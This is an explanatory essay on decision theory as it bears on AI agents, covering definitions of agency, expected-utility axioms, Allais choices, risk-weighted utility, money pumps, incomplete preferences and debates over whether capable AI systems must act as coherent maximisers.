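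Such systems can be hard to tell apart from planners until their environment changes. When humans started using birth control, for example, natural selection did not immediately adjust, because our genes are the result of what led to reproduction in the past.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so if it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.7. If the mouse learns that the cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, it will head left instead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not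 adapt if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take a similar view of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, because the policy is fixed once training ends and only the training process would adapt.

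Whether a system must experience bad results before it adapts is a better test of planning than whether it adapts eventually, since evolution and trial-and-error learning also do that. Suppose an agent has run its old machine every day for a year, and we tell it that from tomorrow the machine will grind wire into dust. A planner that believes us will stop using the machine at once, whereas a system that repeats what worked will stop only after enough bad days. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) describes a similar distinction in neuroscience between habits, which are simple, and planning with a model, which is more flexible but needs more computation.

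However, a planner with an outdated model will make mistakes too. In *LeMémoire* (2026), a planner that remembered its last 50 observations worked on a simulated pushing task in a world that changed every 25 attempts. It succeeded in 52.5 per cent of the first five attempts after a change and 71.5 per cent of the last ten before the next one. So before we conclude that a system isn't planning, we must check that it has had a chance to learn about the change.

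The training method doesn't settle whether an agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences either. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that agents trained without an explicit model of the world still explored where they were uncertain and returned to places they had visited, as planners often do. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's network represents future moves internally even without the search program. On puzzles the network solved, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with its internal activity for the square where that later move would land also made the network less likely to choose the right current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*,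 found look-ahead of up to seven moves, though it varied greatly between positions.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals with several stages must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This gives a mathematical reason to expect capable agents to make forecasts. To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent must choose between two buttons. It succeeds with the left button if a new machine works at most five times in ten, and with the right button if the machine works more often. Its choice shows which result it treats as more likely, and by repeating the question with other numbers we can estimate the probability that its behaviour implies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents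 that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent searches through it to make plans. It also doesn't directly apply to an agent that pursues only paperclips, because it concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. Agents that care only about the next step need not have such a model.

### Agents that follow rules

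An agent could rank its actions by how many paperclips it predicts they would produce, yet reject the top one because a rule forbids it. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) recommends training AI systems to have prohibitions, for example on killing, that no benefit can outweigh. Almost anything an agent does carries some risk of causing a death, so he allows the agent to treat a small enough expected violation as zero. When the rules don't favour one action over another, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected value.

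Barrington uses an example to show that such an agent does not maximise expected value. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and he knows that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it is any other, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nothing will happen if he doesn't.

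If Ronnie knew that chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid him to shoot. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, so the risk of killing her is only 1 per cent. That is small enough to ignore, so he ought to pull the trigger to prevent the many deaths. An agent that maximised expected value would never choose an action that it would reject whichever chamber it knew to be loaded.

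Good's theorem doesn't hold for Ronnie either. If he checked the revolver and found the bullet in chamber 1, he would not shoot, and many people would die. So he can expect a better result by not looking. Barrington denies that such an agent is irrational, since it doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes.

Some philosophers think that following rules can be redescribed as maximising. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Douglas Portmore proposes taking whatever a theory treats as relevant to whether an action is right and using it to rank outcomes. A rule against lying would then become a ranking that puts outcomes in which you lie below those in which you don't. If the ranking only counted lies, maximising would require you to lie once to prevent five other lies, which the rule forbids. To match the rule, the ranking has to give special weight to the lie that *you* would tell *now*.

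Portmore argues that the recipe works for every plausible theory. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) argues that it does not work for several kinds of theory once "maximising the good" is defined precisely, and Paul Hurley argues that it does not work for Kantian ethics or Aristotelian virtue ethics either. Ronnie is a difficult case for the recipe because no utilities for the deaths and the fright alone would produce his choices. The description of each outcome would also have to include how much risk he knowingly took. If descriptions can include anything about how an agent acted, almost any behaviour fits some utility function.

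Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes doesn't change what the agent does. A machine that never uses force against people behaves the same whether we describe it as obeying a rule or as ranking outcomes in which it uses force below all others. It would still behave differently from a paperclip maximiser, whose utility depends only on paperclips.

Designers could also try to avoid consequentialist choice by building an AI that imitates a person or only answers questions. Yudkowsky doubts that this would remove it entirely. An AI that accurately imitates someone planning a factory has to represent that planning somehow, and people would probably ask a question-answering AI for plans and then carry them out.

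## From ranking outcomes to maximising an expectation

An agent that chooses actions for their predicted results still needs a way to compare uncertain results. Suppose it can choose between 1,000 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 2,500 or none. Its preference for more paperclips over fewer doesn't settle the choice, because 1,000 is better than none but worse than 2,500.

If the agent's utility is the number of clips, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2,500 = 1,250, and the agent takes it over the certain 1,000. If its utility is the square root of that number, the certain 1,000 has a utility of about 31.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the agent takes the certain 1,000. Both agents would always choose the larger of two certain piles. But the square-root agent would prefer any certain pile of more than 625 clips to the gamble, while the linear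 agent would need more than 1,250.

Utilities that record only the order of outcomes are called *ordinal*. Averaging them is meaningless, because other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well but could change which average is higher. An average requires *cardinal* utilities, in which the distances between the numbers also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits Frank Ramsey with a 1926 method for measuring these distances. We offer the agent either 1,000 clips for certain or some chance of 2,500 and otherwise none, and vary the chance until it doesn't mind which it gets. This happens at a chance of 0.4 for the linear agent and about 0.63 for the square-root agent. If we set the utility of zero clips to 0 and the utility of 2,500 clips to 1, these chances are the utilities of 1,000 clips to each agent.

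This method assumes that the agent values a gamble at its expected utility. One traditional argument for doing so is that, over enough repetitions of the same choice, the option with the highest average almost certainly comes out ahead. *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online guide by crazy88 (2013), objects that nobody faces the same decision infinitely many times, and that a run of bad luck can ruin a gambler before there have been enough repetitions. A better argument would also apply to an agent that makes only one choice.

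### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied such an argument in the 1940s. They started with preferences between *lotteries*, each of which gives every outcome in a finite set a probability. They then asked which preferences fit the rule of maximising expected utility, and found that four conditions, or axioms, are enough:

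- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability *p* and otherwise N.
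- *Independence*: the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if it likes a chance *p* of L, and otherwise N, at least as much as the same chance of M, and otherwise N. This holds for every N and every *p* above zero.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

sum over all outcomes *o* of L(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ sum over all outcomes *o* of M(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

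where L(*o*) is the probability of *o* in lottery L. The converse is also true: anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so we can replace *u* with *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, much as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Completeness is doubtful for people, who may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. An agent that cares only about paperclips can compare any two certain outcomes by counting the paperclips in each, but it still needs an attitude to risk before it can compare every pair of lotteries.

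Continuity rules out goals that take absolute priority. An agent that treasured one particular paperclip, and counted the others only to break ties, would refuse any risk to that clip for any number of new ones. No probability would make it indifferent between the gamble and keeping what it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who think they feel this way about their own lives would presumably still cross a road to pick up a $10 note, although a car might kill them.

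Independence means that a part common to two lotteries should not affect which one the agent prefers. In crazy88's example, someone who prefers an apple to an orange should also prefer a 55 per cent chance of an apple to a 55 per cent chance of an orange when the alternative in both cases is cholera.

The proof extends Ramsey's method of measurement:

1. Completeness and transitivity let us put the outcomes in order from the worst, W, to the best, B. If the agent is indifferent between W and B, we can give every outcome the same utility and stop.
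2. By continuity, each outcome *o* has a probability at which the agent is indifferent between *o* and a lottery that gives B with that probability and otherwise W. We call this probability *u*(*o*), so *u*(W) is 0 and *u*(B) is 1.
3. Take any lottery and replace each outcome in it with the matching lottery between B and W. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement.
4. The result is a lottery in which only B and W are possible. Its overall chance of B is the sum of L(*o*) × *u*(*o*), which is the expected utility of the original lottery.
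5. By independence again, the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the better chance of B. It therefore ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

For example, suppose the best outcome is 2,500 clips, the worst is none, and the agent treats 1,000 clips as equivalent to a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst. An even chance of 1,000 or 2,500 clips is then equivalent to a 0.7 chance of the best, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities, not whether they come from one draw or two.

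### What the theorem leaves open

*Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians (Levine, 2026), describes an agent that satisfies the axioms as behaving *as if* it maximised the expectation of a utility function. The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything. We construct the function from the agent's preferences between lotteries. crazy88 reports the resulting complaint that the theorem cannot guide action, since an agent that can already rank every lottery knows which one to choose. The paperclip maximiser instead starts with a utility function and probabilities and derives its preferences from them. It therefore satisfies the axioms, but an agent could satisfy them without working this way.

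The axioms do not require a sensible goal, since they concern only how an agent's preferences relate to one another. They also provide no common unit for comparing the strength of different agents' preferences, so we cannot tell from the two utility functions whether the maximiser wants another clip more than a person wants to stay alive.

The theorem does not make utility linear in the number of paperclips, since the square-root agent also satisfies all four axioms. The definition of the expected paperclip maximiser therefore adds the stipulation that the agent is indifferent between any gamble and a guaranteed pile with the same expected number of clips. This stipulation describes the agent's attitude to risk, which we could not deduce from its rationality or its devotion to paperclips.

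### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, as in bets on a fair roulette wheel. An agent deciding whether to build an untested machine has to rely instead on its own degrees of belief. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases by replacing lotteries with *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Building the machine, for instance, yields 3,000 clips in the states where the design works and none in the others.

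Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy six axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, with a single probability function over the states and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The probabilities come from the agent's preferences between bets. Suppose we let it choose between a bet that gives it 1,000 clips if the new machine works and one that gives it 1,000 clips if a fair coin lands heads. If it prefers to bet on the machine, it must think the machine has a better than even chance of working.

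As before, the preferences must be complete and transitive. Savage replaces independence with the *sure-thing principle*, which says that when two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. His other axioms help separate beliefs from desires. An outcome must be equally desirable in every state, and the size of the prize must not change which event the agent would rather bet on. The agent must also prefer some acts to others and be able to divide the possible states into events of very small probability, for example by imagining a long series of coin tosses.

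The paperclip maximiser easily meets the condition about outcomes, because it values a clip the same whatever else is true. People's outcomes need more careful description. Lemonade is better on a hot day than a cold one, for example, so the outcome has to include the weather. But Savage's theorem requires even the maximiser to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that yields 3,000 clips even if a meteorite has destroyed the factory and all the wire.

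The sure-thing principle is also plausible only if the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. But whether someone shuts down the factory tomorrow may well depend on what the agent does today. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids this problem by using the probability of each result *given* the action, as the maximiser's formula does. In his theory, though, an agent's preferences may no longer determine a single set of probabilities.

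Savage's axioms apply to preferences at a single time, so a rule for learning is a further assumption. The standard rule is *conditionalisation*, which says that when an agent becomes certain of some evidence, its new probability for any claim should equal its old probability for that claim given the evidence. The earlier agent is 60 per cent confident that its new machine works, and has a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. Before the test, the probability that the machine works and passes is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that it is faulty and passes is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the machine passes, the agent's confidence should rise to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. If it fails, the agent's confidence should fall to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, and the new machine's expected yield is then about 818 clips, less than the 1,000 from the old one.

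None of this determines the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that began almost certain that wire multiplies under a full moon could satisfy every axiom and update correctly, and it might still waste many nights waiting for that to happen. Conditionalisation also doesn't cover cases where the agent discovers a possibility it had never thought of, because it had not assigned that possibility a probability.

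### The Allais choices in paperclips

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In a paperclip version, the agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets. It first chooses between A and B and then, as a separate matter, between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | none | 5 million | 1 million |
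| C | 1 million | 1 million | none |
| D | none | 5 million | none |

When the prizes are in dollars, most people prefer A to B and D to C. A guarantees them a million, and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. With either C or D they will probably get nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize.

No utility function fits both preferences. A and B have the same result for tickets 12 to 100, so preferring A to B means 0.11 × *u*(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(5 million) + 0.01 × *u*(none). C and D also have the same result for those tickets, so preferring D to C means the reverse. An expected-utility maximiser with a strict preference must therefore choose either A and C or B and D. The paperclip maximiser chooses B and D, because B has an expected yield of 1.39 million clips compared with 1 million for A, and D has an expected yield of 500,000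 compared with 110,000 for C.

Most people choose otherwise, so expected utility theory describes them badly, but this may not show that they choose well. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of the philosopher's book, Ahmed remarks that the mismatch may be irrelevant if the theory is about how people *should* choose.

### Risk as part of instrumental rationality

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that the common choices can be rational. She compares two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to represent both with a utility function that flattens as the money increases, which seems right for Alice but wrong for Bob.

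A flattening utility function also has strange consequences for large bets. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large, which few people would do.

In Buchak's view, agents have to settle three things for themselves: how much they value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how far they will risk something worse for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory leaves the first two to the agent but imposes one answer to the third. Her alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, adds a function *r* that represents the agent's attitude to risk. For a gamble with two outcomes, in which the better one has probability *p*:

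REU = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

The function *r* rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 1 and never falls in between. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², possible gains count for less unless they are certain. An agent with this second function could value every clip equally and still turn down the even chance of 2,500, because the gamble would be worth only 0.5² × 2,500 = 625 to it.

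The square-root agent also values that gamble at 625 clips, and the two agents agree about every gamble between a single prize and nothing. They can differ when the worse outcome is better than nothing. Suppose we offer them a choice between 1,500 clips for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,500. The square-root agent gambles, because it values the gamble at about 1,666 clips. Buchak's agent values it at 1,000 + 0.25 × 1,500 = 1,375 clips and takes the certain 1,500.

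With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst one and adds the gain from each step up, multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. An agent that values every clip equally will make the Allais choices if *r* cubes the probabilities, because B is then worth about 974,000 against 1 million for A, while D is worth 5,000 against about 1,300 for C. Squaring them is not cautious enough, since B still comes to about 1.02 million. So if Buchak is right, an agent could care only about paperclips, value each one equally and be fully rational without maximising the expected number of paperclips.

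Savage's side replies that the common choices are a mistake. On tickets 12 to 100, the agent's choice makes no difference. On any other ticket, A gives the same as C, and B gives the same as D. It is hard to see why a million clips on tickets the agent didn't draw should affect what it wants on the ticket it did. Buchak would answer that the agent has to choose a gamble as a whole, before it knows the ticket, and that a guaranteed minimum is a feature of the whole. This seems a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, although it doesn't show that a guarantee is worth giving up expected clips for.

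Others try to reconcile the common choices with expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), they count the bad result of B as "nothing, and regret at having passed up a certain million", which can have a lower utility than getting nothing without regret. That might be true of people, but it would not help an agent that cares only about paperclips, because getting no paperclips has the same utility for it with or without regret. An agent whose utility also depended on regret would have a different goal.

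The same entry lists other objections to theories like Buchak's. One is that followers of these theories will sometimes refuse free information. The most widely discussed is that followers may make a plan and later prefer to abandon it, which could leave them worse off by their own standards.

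## Whether a capable agent must maximise expected utility

The axioms of expected utility theory describe a maximiser's preferences, but they don't explain why an agent would have such preferences. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a reason in 2007 and 2008, which Yudkowsky later developed: agents that violate the axioms can lose things they value and get nothing in return. Their *coherence argument* goes roughly like this:

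1. If an agent does not act as if it maximised expected utility, some series of choices would lead it into a loss that is certain and avoidable.
2. Capable agents will not have this weakness, because their designers, their training or the agents themselves will remove it.
3. So capable agents will act as if they maximised expected utility.

The conclusion doesn't specify what capable agents value, so it would fit an agent that cures diseases as well as one that makes paperclips, and it doesn't require agents to be perfect. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explains the idea as a claim about what people could detect. If we could notice such a weakness in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too, so we should expect it to look coherent to us. Levine adds that competition might have the same effect without anyone intending it, because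 agents that keep paying for nothing get poorer.

### Money pumps

Preferences are *cyclic* if an agent prefers one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each higher rank brings more prestige for only slightly less pay. But she prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

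She starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. This is a *money pump*. It assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some tiny amount to get it.

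The academic loses her money because she treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance, and that only the last swap costs money. She can see that if she holds the associate contract, she will pay $20 to get the full professorship back. So if she accepts the second swap, she will end up with the full professorship minus $20, and she prefers the assistant professorship to that. She therefore makes the first swap, refuses the second and loses no money.

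However, Gustafsson describes another pump that works even on someone who looks ahead. The dean starts by offering to make the full professorship final for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate contract for free, and if she refuses that too, the assistant contract for free. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship. She reasons backwards:

- At the last offer, she would take the assistant contract over the full one.
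- So at the second offer, she would really be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate.
- So at the first offer, she is choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate contract, and she pays the $20.

She has paid for something she could have kept by saying no three times. If her preferences stay the same as the prices rise, a longer version can cost her more than a million dollars. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, criticise older pumps of this kind for assuming that an agent would still trust its own rationality after acting irrationally. The dean's upfront offer avoids this problem because the academic accepts it straight away and then has no further choices to make.

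Agents that follow Buchak's theory of risk can lose in a similar way, although their preferences contain no cycle. One such agent cubes its probabilities, and in the Allais choices it prefers a guaranteed million clips to a gamble that it values at about 974,000. Suppose it holds the guarantee, and we promise to tell it if its ticket is among the first eleven. If the ticket is, the agent may swap its million for a bet that pays five million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. It would then value the bet at about 3.76 million and make the swap. But before it learns anything about its ticket, planning to swap is equivalent to taking the original gamble, which it values at only 974,000. It would therefore pay us 20,000 clips at the start to withdraw the offer, which leaves it with 980,000 for certain, although it could have kept the full million by refusing to swap.

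*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* (2024) objects that an agent could consider the whole series of choices instead of treating each one as its last. The dean's upfront offer shows that looking ahead isn't enough, but the academic could also make a plan and stick to it. If she resolves to refuse every offer, she keeps her contract for free. But when the last offer comes, she has to turn down a contract she prefers. She also has no best plan to stick to, because whichever contract she aims for, she likes another one more.

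### Options the agent does not rank

The same trick need not work on an agent whose preferences are *incomplete*. Suppose an agent values paperclips and staples but has no rate of exchange between them. It prefers one pile to another only if the first has at least as many of each and more of one. It prefers 1,000 clips to 990, but ranks neither pile above or below 1,000 staples.

This differs from indifference. An agent indifferent between 1,000 clips and 1,000 staples would choose the clips if we added one more, but this agent would still have no preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if we add a dollar to the egg. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) analyses arguments that use small changes like this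 to show that a ranking is incomplete, and concludes that they need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

We can try to pump the agent by offering it 1,000 staples for its 1,000 clips. It doesn't prefer the clips, so it may accept. If we then offer 990 clips for the staples, it may accept again, leaving it ten clips short. But it could equally well refuse either offer, whereas the academic's preferences determined her choice at every step.

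Thornley proposes that an agent can prevent the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up 1,000 clips, so it refuses the 990 and keeps the staples. This does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred 990 clips to the staples.

A rule like this would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent take the worse of two options. Thornley proves that it won't, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X in order to choose between Y and Z, and it likes Y less than X, so the rule tells it to take Z. If it liked Z less than Y, then by transitivity it would also like Z less than X. Both options would then be worse than X, and the agent would have foreseen this and not turned X down.

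A more cautious policy would be to swap only for something the agent strictly prefers. That also protects the 1,000 clips, but the agent can miss chances to gain more. If we offered it 1,000 staples for the clips and then 1,010 clips for the staples, it would refuse the first swap and stay at 1,000 clips. Thornley's policy allows it to make both swaps and end with 1,010.

No utility function that depends only on what the agent ends up with fits its behaviour. Suppose one copy of the agent starts with 1,000 clips and swaps them for 1,000 staples, while another starts with 1,000 staples and swaps them for 990 clips. A maximiser would make the first swap only if the staples had at least as much utility as 1,000 clips, and the second only if 990 clips had at least as much as the staples. Then 990 clips would have at least as much utility as 1,000, which is false. Yet neither copy has swapped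 what it had for something it likes less.

### What the theorems prove

A strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in a way that the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Yudkowsky and others have written that a family of "coherence theorems" shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. In 2023, Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves this:

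| Result | What it proves | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | We can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | They do not mention losses or dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can get an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or if it does not update by conditionalisation | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
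| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that rules out no possible circumstances | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

Omohundro tried to derive all of expected-utility theory from the premise that agents avoid such losses. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that preferences without cycles must rank every option.

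Critics replied that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions, so the phrase "there are no coherence theorems" is misleading. Thornley agrees that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must act like a maximiser to avoid dominated strategies. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether capable agents will have complete preferences. Working out a preference between every pair of options takes effort, and an agent that carelessly filled gaps in its preferences might create a cycle and become easier to exploit.

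Gustafsson has an argument that rationality requires complete preferences. It relies on a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has already passed up. Applied to the clips and staples, the argument is:

1. An agent that has to choose between 990 clips and 1,000 staples may rationally take either, since it prefers neither.
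2. By separability, this is true even if it has just given up 1,000 clips.
3. But going from 1,000 clips to 990 by way of the staples is irrational.
4. An irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice.
5. So the mistake was the first choice, in which the agent gave up 1,000 clips to face a choice between 990 clips and the staples.

Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent must avoid putting itself in that position. He then constructs a money pump in which an agent with incomplete preferences who takes this precaution is forced into a sure loss.

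Thornley rejects the second step, at least as a prediction about AI. Even if rationality requires agents to ignore options they have turned down, a capable AI might remember them, because doing so protects it from loss.

There is another reason to doubt the step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that an expected-utility maximiser chooses without regard to its own past choices. Assuming that every capable agent does the same comes close to assuming that every capable agent is a maximiser. However, Thornley's policy protects an agent only while it remembers what it turned down. If it lost its records between the two offers, it could still lose the ten clips.

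Gustafsson also uses money pumps to argue for the other three axioms. Those arguments take completeness for granted, so they don't apply as they stand to an agent that leaves some options unranked.

Bales (2023) says in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that treasures one paperclip above all the others would give up an ordinary clip to remove a 10 per cent risk to the treasured one, or even a risk of one in a billion. The agent gets something in return, so its loss isn't certain, though the trade may look foolish. Bales suggests that we could drop continuity and use a less restrictive model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. He is more optimistic than Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump for it succeeds for his purpose of modelling how AI systems behave rather than how they decide.

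### Whether capable agents would remove the weakness

The second premise of the coherence argument is plausible because people work to make AI systems more competent, the best systems survive, and AI itself helps to build better ones. Bales accepts that this would probably make a system less exploitable, but he doubts that it would make the system impossible to exploit.

One of Bales's reasons is that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose a company board decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have consistent preferences while the board's preferences form a cycle. Companies face fierce competition and many still use majority votes, so either the cycles rarely do them much harm or voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come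 closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent. He calls these points suggestive rather than decisive, which seems fair, since a board is several agents and an AI might be a single agent.

Immunity to money pumps is also less valuable than it sounds. An exploitable preference does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and has the means. The dean, for example, needed three contracts to offer before pumping the academic. Even perfectly coherent preferences don't protect an AI from someone who cheats it in other ways, such as by feeding it false information or using better knowledge of the stock market to trade against it.

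Removing the weakness would also take effort that developers could instead spend on teaching the system about finance, which might save it more money. Satisfying the axioms exactly can require an impossible amount of computation, though an agent could approximate them. Bales also considers an AI that designs its own successor. If the AI had the academic's cyclic preferences, it could make the successor coherent by reversing her preference for the assistant over the full professorship. But the successor would then pay to swap the assistant professorship for the full one, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

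Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation probably pushes AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often and where others are likely to exploit them. How far it pushes them depends on the advantages and disadvantages in each case, and we can't work these out just from knowing that a system is capable.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

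Even if capable agents did act like maximisers, that fact might not help us predict what they would do. Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of events and the agent's actions.

Take a robot that twitches left or right at each of three steps, following a list of random numbers. Its list happens to read left, right, right. To build its utility function, we give each history one point for every step at which the robot does what its program would make it do:

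U(history) = the number of steps at which the action matches the program

The history left, right, right scores 3. Left, right, left scores 2, and right, left, left scores 0. The robot always produces the history with the highest score, so it maximises this function. The axioms about lotteries don't rule this out, because the program leads to one history with certainty. If a different twitch could keep the robot running for longer, it could collect extra points by departing from its program once. We can fix this by awarding no more points after the first mismatch.

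The robot doesn't protect itself or gather resources, and nobody can exploit it in any meaningful sense. An agent that wants to twitch as many times as possible might make the same movements for a while, but unlike the robot, it would have a reason to prevent breakdowns and secure a supply of electricity.

The same method can rationalise the choices of a money pump's victim. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look cyclic, but perhaps it likes bananas best at the first step, carrots at the second and apples at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time.

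If utility can depend on anything in a history, every agent already maximises expected utility, and the coherence argument's conclusion rules out no behaviour. If utility can depend only on certain things, defenders of the argument need to give a reason to think that capable agents care only about those things.

### Restricting what utility can depend on

Gustafsson says we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks that if you end up with the full professorship minus $20, it is irrational to care whether you could have kept the $20. So the academic can't escape the charge of irrationality by redescribing what she got. This is a reasonable rule for judging people, but we can't use it to predict what an AI will care about.

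Another proposal makes utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, with no record of the agent's actions. The twitching robot would then not count as maximising utility merely by following its list. Shah replies that such functions can't capture everything we are interested in, and that we have no reason to assume an AI would have one. The proposal would also exclude the standard paperclip maximiser, because the total number of seconds that all paperclips exist depends on the whole history of the universe.

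A better requirement is that the function be simple. "Count the clip-seconds" is a short instruction, whereas the utility function for a robot that makes a thousand random twitches has to list every twitch. Bales thinks capable agents may well have fairly simple utility functions, since these are easier to compute with. Shah accepts that an agent that explicitly represents its utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be relatively simple.

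But simplicity isn't sufficient. Shah describes an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. This agent has a very simple utility function but no goal in the world. To exclude it, we also have to require that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on the agent's actions. Bales adds that we need to constrain the agent's beliefs, because strange enough probabilities can make almost any action look like a sensible way to get paperclips.

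Some of Shah's critics accept his construction but dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that an agent can do badly by the standard of what it cares about, even if an observer could invent a utility function to fit its behaviour, and that an agent that notices this has a reason to change.

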